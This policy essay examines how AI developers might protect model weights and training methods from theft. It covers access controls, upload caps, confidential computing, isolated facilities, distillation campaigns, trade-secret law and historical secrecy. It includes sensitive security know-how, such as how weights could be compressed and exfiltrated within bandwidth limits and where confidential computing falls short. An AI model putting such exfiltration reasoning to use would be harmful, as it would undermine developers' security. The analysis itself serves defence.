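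This is a rare case of a developer publicly saying how long it would delay for better security, though the six weeks are also for alignment work. Amodei called the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Their estimate is for when any developer first reaches such capabilities, and Anthropic could lose much more time than that relative to its competitors.

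### Fewer copies and a second signature

At SL2, a company keeps its weights off laptops and encrypts them on its servers. At SL3, it also stores them in a few centrally managed places, so that researchers cannot make their own copies. Researchers lose little beyond the convenience of a nearby copy. The company needs to keep track of copies because a thief needs only the worst-guarded one. These measures stop a burglar with a stolen disk and a hacker who breaks into an ordinary research server, but encryption does not stop an employee who is allowed to decrypt the files.

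A company can stop a lone spy on its staff by requiring a second person to approve access to the weights. At Anthropic, anyone who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a colleague's permission, which expires automatically. This also stops a hacker with one stolen login.

Two conspirators could still succeed, and so could a hacker who controlled two employees' computers. RAND's SL4 benchmark therefore requires a company to wait at least 24 hours before adopting a change to the software that guards the weights. Without the delay, a hacker could propose a change from one computer and approve it from the other overnight, before anyone noticed.

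These rules add hours or days to each sensitive request. That delay is tolerable for weights, which few people need to handle directly, but would be unworkable for documents that engineers open all day. For example, a second signature would not have stopped Linwei Ding from copying Google's files.

### Narrower access for researchers

RAND suggests that researchers who only run a model or train it further should do so through a small set of functions that security staff have checked. For instance, a researcher might send in data and get back the output of the model's last layer.

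Checking the functions takes skill, because one that looks harmless can still leak the model. A function that returned a single chosen weight would reveal almost nothing per call, but a program could call it repeatedly until it had every weight. The restriction would stop a dishonest researcher of any nationality, and anyone using a researcher's stolen login, but it would also break popular tools. Much of the software for debugging models, or for studying how they work inside, needs full access to the weights.

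For researchers who must run their own code on the weights, RAND proposes a quota on output. At one gigabyte a month, one person would need about 167 years to take out two terabytes, while 50 people conspiring, each with that quota, would need 40 months.

RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code with limited output, 50 to work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Some of the experts wanted to cut the total to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Even under RAND's higher limits, fewer than one in 100 employees at a company of 3,000 could copy a model, which is few enough to vet closely.

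### Encryption while the chip is working

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Someone who controls the computer at that moment may be able to read them from its memory. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a sealed part of the processor, which runs only code that the company has approved and signed. This can protect weights from a hacker who controls the rest of the machine and from a cloud company's administrators.

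In 2024, the experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but they did not think it was ready for everyday use. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection relies partly on a separate processor, and vendors generally do not claim that their commercial products resist physical attacks on the chip. Attackers may also be able to cause a leak by combining several permitted operations.

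Chip designers have to add the missing features before manufacturing starts, which takes years, so AI companies need to ask for them early. Researchers also cannot quickly try new code on a chip that runs only signed programs.

### Isolated buildings

The draft SL5 standard bases its building rules on those for the rooms where American intelligence staff handle secret material. It bans wireless devices and generally bans windows. Staff enter through two interlocking doors, to stop anyone from slipping in behind them. Metal shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, because a skilled spy can extract data from them.

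A building like this would stop a hacker whose only way in is the internet, and would make it much harder for an employee to carry out a drive full of weights. It would not keep out attacks hidden in training data, which the company still has to bring in from outside. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to screen all of this data, but say that nobody can yet reliably detect what a sophisticated attacker has planted.

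Of all the rules, these would affect researchers the most. They could not run ad hoc commands in a weight enclave, because the company would have to test and sign every program first. They could experiment more freely on the isolated network outside the enclaves.

Large training runs would also be harder. Each enclave would have to fit in one facility, with no network link to any other enclave. A company that trains one model across several sites might have to send updates between them on encrypted disks, perhaps once a day. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make such training impossible, and list it as an open question.

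### Capping outgoing data

Model weights are easier to defend than most company secrets because they are much larger, as Redwood Research points out in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. If a company limits how fast data can leave the servers that hold its weights, a hacker who fully controls those servers still cannot get the model out quickly.

The time it takes to steal a file is its size in bits divided by the connection speed. At one megabit (a million bits) per second, two terabytes (1.6 × 10^13 bits) takes 1.6 × 10^7 seconds, or about 185 days. A 100-kilobyte memo (800,000 bits) takes 0.8 seconds.

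A thief could reduce the first figure by compressing the weights. Models often store each weight in 16 bits but still work fairly well with 4, so the thief might need to copy only a quarter of the data. The table shows both cases at four speeds. The third speed is roughly the limit in RAND's SL4 benchmark, which allows data equal to at most 5 percent of the weights' size to leave in a year. The slowest speed is RAND's example of a connection for researchers who run their own code.

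| Limit on outgoing data | Full weights (2 terabytes) | Compressed weights (500 gigabytes) | Memo (100 kilobytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | Under 0.001 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 0.8 seconds |
| 25 kilobits per second | 20 years | 5 years | 32 seconds |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 571 years | 143 years | 15 minutes |

None of the practical bandwidth limits in the table would keep a training method secret, because a thief could send out a memo describing it in 15 minutes even over the slowest connection. The limits protect only weights, and RAND advises caution even there, because part of a model may be dangerous by itself and thieves may find better compression. Companies should therefore assume that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth of their full size. A thief could send out that part in less than 19 days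 at one megabit per second.

A cap on outgoing data also conflicts with serving customers, because their answers count toward it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2024 that its models were generating about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, that is 600 gigabytes, so a single cap just high enough to allow it would also allow two terabytes out in a little over three days. A thief using all of that capacity would block every customer's answers, and the company would notice at once. A thief using only 5 percent would need 67 days to take the full weights, or 17 days for the compressed ones, and the extra traffic might look like ordinary growth.

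Developers can make this harder by spreading customers over many data centres, each with its own lower cap, and by watching for unusual traffic. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out less data, for example by removing the model's working notes from its answers before they leave the enclave. RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

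By May 2025, Anthropic had introduced what it called preliminary caps, which it planned to lower until a thief would have little chance of finishing before being detected. Setting the caps also required the company to learn what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic did not publish the limits, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for its models.

Caps on how much data can leave a network do not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so RAND combines them with a ban on devices near the servers. The caps will also protect less if developers learn to fit dangerous abilities into much smaller models.

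### Time and money

In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart said the task force wanted American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. The target in the March 2026 draft is 2028 or 2029, when a company should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

Nevo proposes that the government first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, then build small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones. Full-scale sites would follow, owned by the government and run with help from private partners. He estimates that they would cost tens of billions of dollars.

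He argues that developing these defences does not in itself slow AI research, because companies would adopt the most burdensome ones only when a model needed them. That is true, but six months is a long time to leave weights under weaker protection after a company learns they are dangerous. A state that wanted the model would have a strong reason to try to steal it during those months.

Competition is another obstacle, because a company that slows its research to protect its weights may fall behind rivals that do not. Much of the harm from a theft would also fall on other people. For both reasons, Nevo expects companies to spend too little on security. Nationality rules avoid this problem if the government imposes them on every developer, but so would compulsory security standards.

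### The people who run the controls

Someone has to set the cap, hold the encryption keys and decide which programs the chips will run. Technical controls reduce the number of people a company must trust, but the people it still has to trust could do more damage than an ordinary employee.

Some of the people with access to the weights may work for another company. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are no safer than the cloud provider that stores them. Anthropic's policy covers corporate espionage teams, and the essay applies this to the companies that host its models. If an executive at a cloud provider wanted a copy, the provider's own engineers might be able to make one. Anthropic says its partners must use equivalent controls, including approval by several people and protection against insiders. Confidential computing would also help,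 but commercial versions remain vulnerable to physical attack, and the provider has the chips in its own building.

A company can make it easier to catch administrators who try to steal weights. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes activity logs that the hardware prevents anyone from editing, and frequent tests in which the company's own testers try to steal the weights. Colleagues may also notice warning signs. RAND cites a Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40 percent of cases someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

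AI agents now hold access inside developers' systems too, and no nationality rule reaches them.

A government that still wanted a nationality rule could apply it only to the 20 or so people who can copy the weights, which would hinder research far less than a ban on all foreign staff. Requiring a second person's approval would still be useful, because it would make theft harder for the Americans in that group.

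## Can training methods be protected at all?

Training methods are small enough to get past a cap on outgoing data, and staff who change jobs still remember them. A rival may not need a leak, because it can learn a method from published research or develop it independently.

### Publication and rediscovery

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company had limited discussion of the project even among its own staff, did not publish how it had trained the model, and hid the full reasoning from customers. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on many mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek also published the model's weights and a paper explaining the training.

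OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers. DeepSeek told the referees at *Nature*, which published the R1 paper in September 2025, that it had not copied OpenAI's reasoning, although its web data probably contained some text written by OpenAI's models. Whoever is right, DeepSeek and everyone else learned from the release of o1 that the approach worked. The historian Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that anyone who builds an atomic bomb today has the same advantage over the first builders, because they already know it can be done.

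In the 1960s, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore tested how far a small group could get with that knowledge and public information. It asked three young physicists to design a nuclear bomb from unclassified material, and chose them for their ignorance of the subject, according to the magazine Nautilus. In under three years they produced a design that experts judged workable.

Much AI research is public. Google published the transformer in 2017, and DeepSeek has published seven papers on its main models. Competitors can therefore often find a substitute for a method that an American company keeps secret. By February 2026, DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, all had models in the top 15 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, according to TechInformed.

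### Skill that does not travel on paper

The history of nuclear weapons is also good evidence that documents are not enough. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used designers' recollections to study tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have not put into words and perhaps cannot. They argued that if designers stopped training successors, the world would partly lose the ability to make the weapons and have to reinvent it.

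The Soviet Union had Klaus Fuchs's detailed account of the plutonium bomb but took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. It spent much of that time creating a nuclear industry, so the delay is not a clean measure of missing skill. Livermore's early tests are better evidence that skill matters. The laboratory opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but its first two test weapons failed, and one did not bring down its test tower. The designers were trying new materials and techniques, which made failure more likely, but Dennis also blames their lack of experience. Pakistan reportedly received blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs from China in 1982, which seems to have done little to speed up its programme.

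Dennis reports that the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that the country had only 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War. He concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but will not stop.

AI developers can probably make up for missing experience much faster than weapons developers can, because a weapons laboratory gets few tests, while an AI laboratory can run many small training experiments a week and learn from each failure. Equipment can also replace skill. PCR, a technique for copying DNA, at first worked only for unusually skilled technicians, but laboratories can now buy a machine for it. Free software for training models has also replaced some of the skill that training once required. A rival can also ask a frontier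 model for help. Alibaba used Claude to develop its internal infrastructure for building models and to advance its research on architectures, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

Where experience matters, the quickest way to get it is to hire someone who has it. Berkeley physicists published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but when Merle Tuve wanted one in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure it would work. This is an argument for rules about people, and it suggests that a developer should worry more about losing an experienced team than a folder of documents.

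### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Frontier skill does not seem to spread mainly through people who have worked in the United States. In a June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the careers of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 (53.5 percent) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Eighty had been at an American institution at some point, and most of those are now in China.

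The 80 are the most cited people in the group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Experience abroad also seems more common at the centre of the team, since only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers. But many of the American stays were short. Johnston and Zegart's original 2025 study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that 63 percent of those with American ties had spent just one year in the country.

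An affiliation does not show what someone learned. A student who spent a year in a university laboratory may have learned good research habits but no company's secrets. American export rules would have restricted little of that work, because they exempt research meant for publication. A ban on Chinese staff at American AI companies would not have affected the 145. It might have kept some experienced people out of the companies whose methods DeepSeek most wanted, but the data do not show how many of the 80, if any, had worked at one.

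### What distillation copies

Distillation avoids the need for people in a different way. A developer that trains its model on Claude's answers gains some of Claude's skill without learning how Anthropic produced it. Anthropic has twice published counts of the exchanges (a request and its answer) that it attributes to Chinese developers. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the February figures. The September figures come from a later Anthropic report, as summarised in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.

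| Company | Reported in February 2026 | Reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

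Anthropic says Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Alibaba saved the reasoning and used it to train its Qwen models. The campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned one pool of almost 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. MiniMax also adapted quickly in the earlier campaign, sending nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

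These numbers are small for training data, though large for customer accounts. If the 151 million answers to Alibaba averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total 151 billion tokens, about 1 percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for the main training run of its V3 model. Distillers therefore still have to do their own main training run. They save effort in the later stages, where a developer teaches the model to reason, write code and use tools, and where a few good examples are as useful as a great deal of ordinary text.

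The September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the Chinese companies develop models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. It also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. Yet the White House had acknowledged in April that distilled models do not fully match the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

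None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment, but the Chinese government has replied several times. Its embassy called the April accusations "pure slander" (PC Gamer), and in September the foreign ministry told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July Beijing had accused American companies of training on Chinese examples (The Straits Times, 2026, *China accuses US AI firms of using its data*).

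The ministry is right about distillation as a technique, and Anthropic agrees that developers legitimately distil their own models. The dispute is about false accounts and breaches of contract. Anthropic's evidence includes internet addresses and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is fairly specific, but outsiders cannot check it, and Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on them. Even if every count is accurate, the number of exchanges measures how hard a company tried, and nobody has published a good estimate of how much its model improved.

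Developers can make distillation harder. In October Anthropic said new safeguards had left distillers with 90 to 99 percent less data to harvest, while blocking fewer than 0.1 percent of harmless requests. Some customers had to rewrite software that edits earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic had earlier launched Fable 5 with hidden safeguards, because visible ones are easier to probe, but then apologised and made them visible, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Three months later the intelligence agencies also recommended a hidden measure, suggesting that companies quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and never know.

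Some distillers don't need an account, because the resellers who provide access to American models in China often save their customers' conversations and sell them. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this much harder to stop than direct distillation campaigns, since the developer sees only ordinary questions from a reseller's account.

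A distiller does not learn the training method, so it has to distil again when the next model comes out. That keeps it behind, but perhaps not by much.

### Lawsuits and non-compete clauses

A developer whose methods leak can sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The developer must show that the method was valuable because others did not know it, that it took reasonable steps to keep the method secret, and that someone acquired, disclosed or used it improperly. The Act permits reverse engineering and independent discovery. If DeepSeek worked out how to train R1 independently, OpenAI has no claim under the Act, however similar DeepSeek's method is to its own.

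Distillation is a less certain case. Studying a product's answers looks like reverse engineering, which the Act allows. But the Act treats misrepresentation as an improper means, and a company that opens thousands of accounts under false names has misrepresented itself. A court would also have to decide whether an ability is a secret when anyone can see it in answers sold to the public.

Suits against foreign companies can succeed, though slowly. In 2008 engineers left Motorola's Malaysian office for Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, and took thousands of confidential documents with them. Motorola sued in 2017. In 2020 a Chicago jury awarded it $764.6 million, which the judge later reduced. AI developers would go through several generations of models in the twelve years between the engineers' departure and the verdict.

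An engineer who leaves with only what they remember is harder to sue than one who copied files. Employees may use the general skill they gained in a job but not the employer's secrets, and the two are hard to separate in someone who trains models. The Defend Trade Secrets Act does not allow a judge to bar someone from a new job merely because of what they know. Criminal cases require even more proof, which is why Linwei Ding's convictions for economic espionage did not stand.

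A non-compete clause, in which an employee promises not to join a rival for a certain time, avoids these problems of proof because the employer only has to show where the former employee now works. But California, where most frontier developers are based, has voided such clauses for employees since the nineteenth century, and since 2024 the ban has expressly covered clauses signed in other states. Britain enforces reasonable ones. *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that some Google DeepMind staff there had to wait up to a year before joining a competitor, and that the company paid them during that time.

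Michigan provides some evidence of what might happen if California lifted its ban on non-compete clauses. Michigan accidentally repealed its ban in 1985. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) compared the state's inventors with those in states that kept their bans, and found that job moves fell by about 8 percent. A similar fall in California would slow the spread of methods between American companies a little. It would do less to keep methods from reaching China, where an American employer would struggle to enforce the clause. Lifting the ban might also push researchers towards places that do not enforce such clauses, as later research on Michigan found.

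### Pay, silence and compartments

Companies can also pay people to stay. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and a developer facing such offers has to respond with cash or shares that vest over several years. Higher pay keeps employees' unwritten skills and other knowledge in the company, and managers do not have to guess who is loyal. However, it does not stop an employee who already works for a foreign intelligence service from passing on what they know.

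American developers also publish less than they used to. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, data or training method. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. If rivals need about that long to find an idea themselves, the delay may provide most of the protection that secrecy could offer. Holding back papers also hurts researchers, because published work helps their careers.

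Dividing the work into compartments limits what any one employee can give away. Suppose a company splits its training recipe into ten parts, and each researcher knows only one. A spy, or a researcher who joins a rival, can then reveal only a tenth of the recipe. But if n researchers leave for the same rival, and each is equally likely to have worked on any part, the rival obtains on average 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) parts, which is about four parts from five researchers and nearly nine from 20. Compartments therefore protect well against a single spy but poorly against years of ordinary hiring. They also fail if the person who leaves is one of the few who put the parts together, so a company that divides its work this way should vet those people as closely as the staff who can copy weights.

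Compartments also limit what the company's researchers learn from one another. Livermore's failures suggest that reading another team's documents is no substitute for working with that team, and a researcher who cannot see a colleague's failed experiments may well repeat them. No AI company has published a measurement of how much learning is lost this way.

### The price of secrecy in wartime patents

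The best measurements come from the Second World War. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies a 1940 law that let the US Patent Office order applicants to keep their inventions secret, with penalties that soon rose to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office issued more than 11,000 orders, covering about one in 25 applications, on subjects from radar to synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all of them on November 30, 1945.

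Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would mislead. Gross instead used the fact that secrecy ended on a common date, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years but one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared secret patents with ordinary ones from the same field and year, then measured how the difference changed over the war. Among companies and inventors without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. The gap was widest for citations in patents that others filed three or four years afterwards, and then faded. Long secrecy seems to have reduced follow-on invention for a few years, but not permanently.

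Companies with a high share of their patent applications under secrecy orders were also less likely to patent in the same field after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small companies and those without a government customer reacted most. Gross cannot be certain whether they invented less or only patented less. Some sales were probably lost too, since almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 product catalogues. By the 1949 edition, those terms were no longer underrepresented.

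The orders kept the inventions out of public view. New words from the titles of secret patents did not become noticeably more common in other patents and in books until 1945. But these word counts cannot show what spies obtained, and Gross left out the patents of the Manhattan Project, whose secrets did leak.

Only part of this carries over to AI. A wartime order could stop a company from selling its invention, but a developer that hides a training method still sells the model, so it has as much reason as before to invent. The loss to everyone else probably carries over, because researchers outside the company cannot build on a method they have never seen. That loss may be smaller and last months instead of years, because rivals quickly work out the same methods themselves.

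Government secrecy orders on training methods would be much closer to the wartime case. Small developers without a government customer would probably suffer most, as their counterparts did in the 1940s. Officials would also first have to find out what the methods are. The Patent Office did not have this problem because wartime inventors described their work in their patent applications, but AI developers have little reason to file applications for methods they want to hide.
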